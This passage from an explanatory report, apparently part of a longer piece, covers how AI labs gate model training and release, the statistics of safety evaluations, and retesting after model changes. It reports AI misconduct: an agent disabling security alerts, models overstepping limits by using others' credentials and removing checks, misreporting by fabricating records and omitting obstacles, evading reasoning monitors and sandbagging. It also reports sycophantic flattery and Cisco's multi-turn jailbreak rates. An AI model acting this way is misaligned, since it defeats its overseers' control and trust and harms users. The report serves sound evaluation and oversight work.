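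At this gate, the main evidence is about alignment and how easily people can monitor the model. Some tests look for a specific failure, such as getting around a security restriction. Others recreate real programming sessions from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see what the new model would have done. A model is easier to monitor if it writes in its step-by-step reasoning that it intends to cheat than if it cheats without mentioning it.

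In OpenAI's description of these replays, the new model starts from the same point as in the recorded session. It may act differently from the original model, so there is no recording of what would have happened next. A second language model therefore invents the responses to its actions, using a snapshot of the code and the recorded tool calls. This lets OpenAI test the new model on realistic work without giving it access to live systems. However, a small inconsistency in an invented response can reveal that the session is artificial, and the new model may change its behaviour.

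OpenAI also applies its public classifiers internally, including those against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Staff who use Codex generally must turn on Auto-Review, a tool that examines risky actions and sends them back to the user. OpenAI monitors everything that frontier models do inside the company, especially attempts to send data out.

An incident that OpenAI disclosed shows why monitoring is needed. A user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system, and disabled security alerts. Nobody had asked it to do anything harmful, and a test for deliberate sabotage might well have missed the problem.

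As in training, the SAG may review the decision and the board committee oversees it. Besides approving or rejecting a model, a company can give it to a few teams first, restrict its permissions, or delay wider use until monitoring is ready. The company then uses what it learns from this stage as evidence for the next one.

### Release

Release exposes a model to far more users and tasks, and to people who try to make it cause harm. OpenAI therefore runs more alignment and safety evaluations, and uses an automated system to attack the safeguards of its most advanced models. It also reviews the alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. OpenAI publishes the results in a system card.

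OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to audit models for problems that its fixed tests miss. An auditor alters a task, observes how the model responds and adjusts its next attempt. Auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them, and making up replacement records without telling the user. When staff confirm that a finding exposes a gap in the tests, they turn it into a fixed test for comparing later models.

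Test results may still not match what happens after release. One OpenAI study examined models that often reason about what they are being tested for. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect if they behaved well only when watched. But models that scored better in the tests tended to behave better in real use. Such tests can therefore help at a gate that requires a new model to be no worse than the last, but they are weaker evidence that a model will misbehave less than once in 10,000 tasks.

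OpenAI can approve a release, withhold it, or restrict who gets the most dangerous capabilities. Vetted security specialists can use more powerful cyber capabilities through a programme called Daybreak, and a similar programme, Rosalind, covers life sciences. After release, OpenAI searches for users who may be planning cyberattacks or biological weapons, and can combine evidence from several accounts. These investigations may catch misuse that a filter misses, but some harm may already have occurred by then.

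### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also keep these decisions inside the company. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, reports that Anthropic took high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of its directors. For some models, Anthropic's policy at the time required an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy around its Risk Reports.

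Google DeepMind's procedure starts when a model reaches an alert threshold, a warning level in its tests. Staff draw up a response plan, which one or more internal bodies must review and approve. These may include the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Their power to approve the plan gives them more formal authority than OpenAI's SAG, which only makes a recommendation. However, the published wording uses "and/or", so it is unclear which of them must agree.

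Outside assessors may examine the evidence, but they do not make the decision. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November 2026. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of the four, Transluce, hopes to learn in early 2027 how evaluation results affect decisions to release models.

### What the gates have stopped

OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. GPT-6 Astra was an early test of this rule. OpenAI placed the model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while approved defenders can get fuller access. The rule might have stopped development for a long time, but the release came within weeks of the first warning. This was consistent with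 the rule if OpenAI had specified the required safeguards by September. However, OpenAI wrote the standard, determined the model's level and judged its own safeguards.

OpenAI did hold back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September it announced that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. These are faults in behaviour, so a model can have them without crossing any capability threshold. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI established stronger safeguards and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version.

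OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as a more efficient model for everyday work. thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes several safety findings from their system card. OpenAI judged both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model rated High for AI self-improvement that OpenAI had released outside the company. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

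That last result is about how accurately the model reports what it has done, and a similar concern was one of OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have considered the change small, or may have cared more about whether the model stayed within its authority. Either way, a model did not have to match its predecessor on every safety test to pass the release gate. OpenAI also found that both models were worse at resisting jailbreaks, and partly solved the problem by adjusting how they refuse high-risk requests.

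Another finding weakens the evidence at the earlier gates. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its step-by-step reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring during training and internal use, so if this trend continues, it would need stronger evidence from other sources. The blogger thinks OpenAI's extra monitoring and alignment checks are worthwhile but doubts they would be enough when it mattered most.

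OpenAI soon extended the release. In late November, it began offering paying ChatGPT users a version of GPT-6.2 for ordinary conversation, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, a Polish news report. OpenAI rated that version Critical in cybersecurity as well. OpenAI can therefore release a model it rates Critical, but any release depends on the safeguards around the model.

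### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic used an earlier gate when it postponed pretraining its next model. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, a report on Amodei's essay of 30 November, puts the delay at six weeks or more. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The company had also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Each of these three measures addressed a different risk.

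Amodei said the delay had let Anthropic move people to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This suggests staff used the time, but the number of fixes does not show how many serious weaknesses remain. Anthropic will decide whether to begin in January based on its own judgement of its progress.

Amodei considered six weeks substantial because American developers are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to WPXI, an American television station that carried the Associated Press report. A developer that stops at a gate may lose much of its lead to competitors that keep training.

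Anthropic will now also wait 14 days before it uses any new advanced model to help build the next ones. The concern is that a better model could speed up research, which would produce a still better model sooner, and so on. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason.

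Unlike most gates, this one opens after a fixed time. No test result automatically extends the 14-day wait, though staff can use the time to study the model. The wait sets a minimum delay between finishing a model and using it to develop its successor. If a company finishes a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait keeps the latest one out of development for about 12% of the cycle. If AI assistance shortens the cycle to 30 days, the same wait takes up almost half of it, so the rule slows the company most when AI is speeding up development, which is the situation the rule is meant to prevent.

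Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would keep the newest model out of development for half to three-quarters of a 120-day cycle. Reuters took the gap between his recommendation and Anthropic's rule as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

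His essay also proposes legislation that would take some of these decisions away from developers. Government agencies or organisations they license would run mandatory tests. The law would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

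## How can a pass or fail be decided when results vary?

A test that finds ten failures in 1,000 prompts measures one sample of a model's behaviour. Running it again might produce six failures or fourteen. To decide whether the model passes, someone has to set beforehand what failure rate is tolerable and how strong the evidence must be that the true rate is lower.

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) treat the pass or fail decision as a hypothesis test. They start by assuming that the model's failure rate is at or above the tolerance, and certify the model only if its results would be very unlikely under that assumption. Passing an unsafe model is a type I error, and failing a safe one is a type II error. They cap the chance of a type I error at a level chosen in advance, such as 5%, and then try to make type II errors as rare as the data allow.

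The starting assumption about whether a model is safe can matter more than the 5%. Suppose a company tolerates a failure rate of 1% and sees one failure in 30 prompts. If it presumes the model is safe and stops it only when the test proves that the rate is too high, the model passes, because a model exactly at the limit would fail at least once in 26% of such tests. Under Feng and colleagues' rule, the model does not pass. Even 30 prompts without a failure would not be enough, since a model at the limit would achieve that 74% of the time. Presuming safety also means that a company can pass more models by testing them less, because a smaller test is less likely to prove that the rate is too high.

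A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty as a range. If evaluators repeated the whole test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual calculation. For an observed failure rate p in n independent trials, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p.

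Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The observed rate is 21% with a standard error of about 6 points, so the confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 33%. The formula is only approximate for so few runs, but this model would clearly fail a gate with a 1% tolerance. The interval applies to further runs of the same test, in which the model had internet access and no cyber safeguards, and does not estimate how often the model would take such actions for an ordinary customer.

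### What a clean test can show

The formula breaks down when there are no failures, because it gives a standard error of zero. Evaluators can work out an upper limit directly. If a model's true failure rate is p, it gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

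(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 300 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. A single failure would raise that upper limit to about 1.6%. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses will get through 300 trials without a failure 97% of the time. If people use it a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Showing that its failure rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trials. A developer can run that many if the tests are short questions marked by software, but not if each test needs a biologist or a day of computing.

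Small tests also stop many safe models. The table compares two gates for a tolerance of 1%, both with a type I error of at most 5%.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing if the gate allows no failures in 300 trials | Chance of passing if it allows up to 20 failures in 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| 1% (the limit) | 5% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 74% | Almost 100% |
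| 0.01% | 97% | Almost 100% |

A model with half the tolerated failure rate will usually fail the smaller test and pass the larger one. With more trials, the developer can allow a few failures without passing unsafe models more often.

The upper limit also depends on the formula used. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a way for regulators to certify AI systems using Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes very little about the data. After 300 clean trials, this formula gives an upper limit of about 7% instead of 1%. The paper acknowledges that such caution may lead developers to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. It also warns regulators that no certificate of this kind can rule out a true rate above the certified limit.

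### Prompts that resemble one another

The rule of three applies to independent trials, and safety prompts often aren't independent. A team may write 30 scenarios and have a language model rephrase each in ten ways. If all ten versions of a scenario succeed or fail together, the team has 30 trials instead of 300, and seeing no failures puts an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate.

Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which account for how closely the scores within a group agree. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, it was nearly twice the ordinary one, and on another reading test the correction was only 10%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases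 by resampling whole questions. A program repeatedly draws questions at random, keeping all versions of each question together, and records how much the result changes from one draw to the next.

Asking each question several times reduces the variance of a score, but it can't remove the part that comes from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions are spread evenly from easy to hard, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third compared with one, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers steadier, because this changes the behaviour that evaluators want to measure. In another of his examples, it also triples the variation between questions.

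Whether to count uncertainty from the choice of test questions depends on the claim being tested. NIST's 2026 publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The uncertainty interval is wider for the population, so a difference between two models may be statistically significant on the fixed set but not for the population. A developer can use the narrower interval if its rule concerns a fixed list of forbidden requests, but a claim about misuse needs the wider one because attackers don't limit themselves to a list.

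### Is the new model worse than the last one?

Many gates compare a new model with its predecessor. For these gates, both models should answer the same prompts, and evaluators should compare the results prompt by prompt, which Miller calls a paired analysis.

Suppose the old and new models both fail on 40 of 1,000 prompts, only the old one fails on another 10, and only the new one fails on another 25. The failure rate is 5% for the old model and 6.5% for the new one. If evaluators treat these as two separate samples, the 95% interval for the increase runs from −0.5 to 3.5 points, so the increase could be noise. A paired analysis has less noise because both models get the same result on most prompts, including most of the difficult ones. Its interval runs from 0.3 to 2.7 points, which suggests that the new model is worse.

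A small test can easily produce an interval that includes zero even when two models differ in safety, so such an interval does not prove that they are equally safe. A stricter approach is to set the largest acceptable increase in advance, perhaps one point, and pass the new model only if the whole interval lies below that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses limits of this kind. It also compares two samples from the same model, because any difference between them must come from the measurement.

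### One set of weights or a whole recipe

Two models trained from the same recipe can have different weak points, as happened in the experiments with repeated training. Suppose a developer runs a recipe three times and tests each model on 1,000 prompts, and the models fail on 1%, 2% and 6% of them. The average failure rate is 3%, and the standard deviation between runs is √((2² + 1² + 3²)/2), or about 2.6 points. The sampling error for a model with the average failure rate is only √(0.03 × 0.97/1,000), or about 0.5 points. Most of the difference in their failure rates therefore comes from training.

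If the developer wants to release the first model, only that model's result matters, because users will never encounter the other two. Its observed failure rate is 1%, with an interval from about 0.4% to 1.6%. If the developer wants to approve the recipe, for instance so that engineers can retrain each month with fewer tests, the spread between runs matters much more. The standard error of the average is 2.6/√3, or 1.5 points. With only three runs, the 95% interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors from the average instead of 1.96, so the recipe's average failure rate could be nearly 10%. A fourth run might have an even higher rate. Testing each model on 100,000 prompts would hardly help, because there would still be only three runs.

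### Repeated attempts at a gate

Developers usually test several checkpoints before they release one. If an unsafe checkpoint has a 5% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe checkpoints passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Checkpoints from the same training run resemble one another, so the chance may be lower. It may be higher if the developer trains the model towards the tests.

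nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, raised this problem after reading Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. Anthropic had run the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model and used the results to guide training. The released model could have been the first "lucky roll" to pass, while still tending to fail similar tests that nobody had used to select it.

Two researchers who co-wrote Anthropic's alignment assessment replied that the team had kept changing its attacks instead of using a fixed set of tests, and that after using one evaluation heavily in training it gave more weight to others. One conceded that many of the same problems would eventually arise with changing attacks too. The other said that the team had not kept any test completely hidden until the end. Both stressed that the assessment was not meant to be a safety case. Changing the attacks and giving more weight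 to other evaluations makes a lucky pass less likely, but it doesn't give an outsider a way to calculate how likely one was.

The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed risk among the attempts. If ten attempts may carry a combined 5% risk of passing an unsafe model, each can carry only about 0.5%. If the tolerated failure rate is 1%, each checkpoint would then need about 530 trials without a failure instead of 300. A developer can also reserve some tests for a single use on the finished model. But nostalgebraist points out that if the model fails, the developer will presumably use the result to fix it, and the test will no longer be independent of the training.

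A long list of tests causes the opposite problem. If a safe model has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it will fail at least one 64% of the time. Staff who expect this may start explaining away real failures.

### When a language model marks the answers

Human experts can't read every answer in a test with 10,000 trials, so evaluators often use a language model as the judge. Feng and colleagues describe a judge by how often it flags a real failure and how often it wrongly flags an acceptable answer. If these rates are 90% and 5%, a model that never fails will appear to fail 5% of the time. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time, the most the test tolerates, will appear to fail 5.85% of the time, which is 90% of the 1% that are real failures plus 5% of the other 99%.

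The gate now depends on a difference of 0.85 points. If the team estimated the 5% from 100 acceptable answers labelled by people, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and having the judge mark more answers won't reduce it. Feng and colleagues account for this uncertainty when they calculate the pass mark. This controls type I errors but stops more safe models than if the judge's error rates were known exactly. If the judge is accurate enough, their method still passes more safe models than a test that uses only the human labels. One of their main examples uses a tolerance of 25%, where a few points of error matter much less than at 1%.

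### Safety margins

An interval holds only for conditions like those of the test. For example, the kind of certificate in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) assumes that the model's weights, its standing instructions, the method of generating text and the mix of prompts all stay the same between certification and use. The mix of prompts often changes in real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the settings in which evaluators tested the model.

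*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends explicit safety margins when developers extrapolate from a test to real use. If a developer tolerates a 1% failure rate and thinks that real users might provoke failures five times as often as its test prompts do, it should require an upper limit of 0.2% on the test failure rate. Showing this takes about 1,500 trials without a failure. The developer can't calculate the factor of five from the test results and has to estimate it from experience with earlier models or from expert judgement.

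For dangerous capabilities, evaluators can add a safety margin by making the test task easier than the real one. When testing whether a model can carry out an attack, they might leave out an awkward step, such as registering a misspelled web address. A model that fails the easier version would probably fail the full attack too.

### Ruling out a danger or failing to find it

In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues gave four Claude models opportunities to sabotage safety research and found no unprompted sabotage. How reassuring that is depends on the number and variety of the opportunities, and on whether the evaluators would have recognised sabotage. If a judge catches only half of all failures, finding none in n trials gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 6/n instead of 3/n.

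Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed an incident. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan had missed some other transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged by an initial scan of these, and the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

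The wider search is much better evidence than the first one. Finding all four known incidents only weakly suggests that the scan works, since a scan that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. A developer can get better evidence by planting dozens of realistic failures among the transcripts and counting how many the scan finds.

Studies with human participants have a similar weakness because they are usually small. Suppose four of 20 novices succeed at a laboratory task with a model's help, and two of another 20 succeed without it. The difference is not statistically significant, so a company might report that it found no evidence of a dangerous effect. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from a reduction of 12 percentage points to an increase of 32, so the study is far from ruling out a dangerous effect.

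### How often evaluations report uncertainty

Recent evidence suggests that evaluators often omit these statistics or get them wrong, though most of it concerns AI evaluation in general rather than safety gates. According to *evalci* (2026), the literature has mostly treated evaluations as exact measurements and reported scores without error bars. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half as large as it should be, the correct interval is twice as wide as the published one, and some results that appeared to pass would not.

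*Evaluation Cards* (2026) applied a common reporting format to 101,843 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and found systematic gaps in what evaluators disclose. Such gaps make it hard to calculate an interval for a reader, who needs to know at least the number of trials and how the evaluators grouped them. NIST wrote in its 2026 request for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

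Developers themselves have started to ask for better reporting. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* lists three priorities from Anthropic's advice of November 2026: deciding what to measure before testing, checking AI judges against human judges, and reporting uncertainty. Miller, who works at Anthropic, had recommended reporting standard errors two years earlier.

### Errors that more samples cannot remove

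A larger sample makes a test's result more precise, even if the test measures the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan gives the company's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would also fail to direct a person in crisis towards help. Asking it 10,000 more questions would measure its refusal rate more precisely without revealing that failure.

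**Weak elicitation** has the same effect on tests of dangerous capability. Suppose a model solves 2% of hacking tasks with a bare command line, and 30% when evaluators give it better tools and several attempts. Repeating the bare command line test will still give a result near 2%. Wording can also affect scores, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends asking for the same knowledge in several ways.

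A model may also do badly on purpose. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's August risk report considers this possibility, including that a misaligned model might underperform to get itself released or to reduce the monitoring it faces. One of the Claude 4 co-authors who replied to nostalgebraist suggested fine-tuning the model on tasks like those in the test. If it still does badly, it probably lacks the ability.

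**Test recognition** affects measurements of behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high for evaluation awareness in 43% of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigating system examined the model's internal activity, and a judge gave a high score only when signs of awareness were connected to a specific choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

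The safety margin needed depends heavily on how often a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 1%, and a twofold safety margin would cover the error. If it recognises nine tests in ten, they will measure 0.2%, and many plausible margins would be too small. Tests can also overstate the rate of misbehaviour. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and a model that believes this may take less care than it would on a real company's network.

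More realistic tests should reduce the problem. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* added measures to make automated audits look less like tests, and later evaluations have used scenarios based on real internal transcripts. nostalgebraist recommends giving the model useful work to do, on computers full of ordinary clutter, and checking repeatedly whether it believes the scenario. Evaluators could also estimate the effect by running each scenario twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without, and comparing the results. This would still miss the effect of any signs that evaluators failed to notice and left in both versions.

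Single-prompt tests miss harm that develops over a conversation. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Each question may look harmless on its own.

A single-prompt result is not enough to calculate the risk of a conversation, because attackers learn from each reply, so the chances of failure at each message are not independent. If they were, a model with a 1% chance of failing at each message would fail in 9.6% of ten-message conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the networking company Cisco tested 15 commercial models with both single prompts and conversations. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate of attacks rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations. For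 OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it rose about ninefold, to nearly 25%. For Anthropic's models, it rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%.

No single safety margin would correct for this. A factor of five would have been too small for GPT-5.4 and larger than necessary for Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's Nova models did better in conversations than on single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest conversational rate of all, at 7.89% (Cisco, *proprietary problems*, 2026). Results also depended on settings. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its conversational rate by more than 40 points. The models also ranked differently on the two kinds of test, so a gate that requires a new model to be no worse than the old one could pass it on single prompts and fail it on conversations.

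## What has to be tested again when a model changes?

Developers usually change a model after testing it. They train it further, connect it to new tools or change the software around it, and any of these changes can make an earlier result a poor guide to what users will get. An outdated test requires the same work as a failed one. Someone finds the cause, changes the data, the training or the safeguards, tests again, and decides whether the model can go ahead.

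Finding the cause of a bad answer matters because the same answer can have several causes. If a model recommends a dangerous dose, the error may come from its training data, from a reward that favours agreeable answers, or from a classifier that failed to block the reply. If the classifier is broken and developers retrain the model instead, the system might pass the next test while the classifier still misses every other request it should catch.

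The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, contains a version of this loop. If a company that has signed the Code cannot show that a model's risks are acceptable, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again. The new assessment starts with identifying the risks, not with the test that failed, so the company must consider whether its fix has created new risks. It may reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply.

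OpenAI went through such a loop in 2026 with a model trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to behave better over long tasks. Before restoring limited access, it also began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. Sometimes the fault is outside the model, as with the gap in OpenAI's network barrier in September 2026.

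### Which changes are material?

The table lists common changes and the earlier results that each change puts in doubt. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message.

| Change | Results most in doubt | Results most likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| More post-training | Refusals and behaviour, even on subjects the new data never mentioned | Few, without at least a quick check |
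| New system prompt | Behaviour, and resistance to jailbreaks | Tests of ability that did not use the old prompt |
| New tools | What the model can do in several steps, and how it uses its access | Tests of knowledge without tools |
| Longer reasoning | Scores on hard tasks, and resistance to jailbreaks | Tests of a classifier on stored requests |
| Different safety filter | Safeguard tests of the whole system | Tests of the model without any filter |

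A change can also make a system safer. In Cisco's tests, turning on step-by-step reasoning made one model much harder to attack in conversation. Engineers have to test each change to learn whether it makes the system more or less safe.

Under the Code, a company must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case that the risks are acceptable. The European Commission's examples of changes that can do this are further post-training, additional tools and more computing at the time of use. The case can also be undermined when the model itself has not changed, for example if customers put it to a new use, a similar model causes a serious incident, or researchers find a much better way of testing. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before the changed version reaches the market.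 In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem.

The Code sets no numerical threshold for "materially", but a company must state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its case. For example, a company's case might assume that customers cannot fine-tune the model, and list the sale of fine-tuning as a condition that would invalidate it. If the company later starts selling fine-tuning, the case no longer holds, and nobody needs to debate whether the change is large. This works only for conditions that the company thought to include. Anthropic's trigger, a "significantly" more capable model, also depends on judgement.

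Signing the Code is voluntary, though companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026.

### Models similar to one already assessed

Repeating every test for every model would waste effort on models that add no danger. The Code therefore allows lighter treatment of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company makes this comparison separately for each risk, and three conditions must hold:

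- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The company may disregard negligible differences, and small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

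A model can serve as the reference if it has completed a full assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has the report. A model that was on the market before the Commission published the chapter also qualifies if the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

For a similarly safe model, the company doesn't need independent evaluators before release and doesn't have to give them free access afterwards. The company can also skip publishing a summary and, if the model qualifies for every identified risk, the six-monthly updates to the AI Office. It must still justify the comparison in its report. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that releases Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the developer can show that Opus, the largest, is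 safe, and if it protects Sonnet and Haiku in similar ways, it will have little left to do for the two smaller models.

This reasoning is strong when the large model is safe because it lacks an ability. If Opus cannot help a novice make a weapon, even after evaluators have tried hard to draw the knowledge out, a smaller model that scores lower on every relevant test probably can't either. The reasoning is weaker when the large model has the knowledge and is safe only because of its refusals and classifiers, since benchmarks of ability don't measure how well the smaller model's refusals hold up. Chang and colleagues found that even models trained on the same data, but in separate pretraining runs, could fail on different jailbreaks.

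The third condition covers only known differences in safeguards, and a company that has done little adversarial testing of the smaller model will know of few. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a wide safety margin for uncertainty. The exemption from testing before release also applies to outside evaluators, so the company must still test its safeguards itself.

Small increases could also add up. Suppose a company releases ten models, each scoring one point higher than the last, and treats every increase as minor. If outsiders tested only the first, and each model could serve as the reference for the next, the tenth would score nine points higher than the one they tested. The Code requires a reference model to have completed the full assessment, but it is unclear whether a model that used the exemptions meets this requirement. Comparing every new model with the last one that outsiders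 tested would avoid the problem.

If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, which is a long time for a model in wide use. The company may have to act sooner if there is a serious incident with a similar model, because it must then update the report.

### Testing a checkpoint instead of the released model

Developers face a similar question within a single training run, because evaluators often start testing a checkpoint while other staff are still improving the model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises complaints about this practice and a lack of time, which people involved in testing the reasoning model o3 made to the Financial Times in 2025 as OpenAI prepared to release it. They said testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but had only days for o3. A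 former technical employee called it bad practice to test a checkpoint that the company would go on to change.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said automated testing had made the work more efficient and the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group judged both models below the High threshold in all three tracked categories.

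Whether testing a "nearly identical" checkpoint is good enough depends on what happened after the checkpoint and what the test measured. A few more days of post-training on politeness are unlikely to teach a model virology, so an ability well below a threshold will probably stay below it. Refusals are less stable. Even harmless fine-tuning data weakened them in Fraser and colleagues' experiments, though reordering the post-training examples made little difference in Chang and colleagues'. The employee's criticism is therefore most serious for tests of behaviour and safeguards, and for models already close to a threshold.

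A developer could largely settle such a dispute by running its automated tests on both versions and publishing both sets of results with a list of the changes between them. If the results match, the slower expert studies on the checkpoint are more credible, and if they differ, the experts know which parts to repeat.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI regularly updates the models in ChatGPT without giving them new names. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year before releasing another on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

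OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One of them added a reward during reinforcement learning based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and its account includes no results from retraining the model with one change left out at a time.

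In the terms of the V-model, the parts passed their unit tests and the fault appeared when engineers joined them. But OpenAI also tested the combined model:

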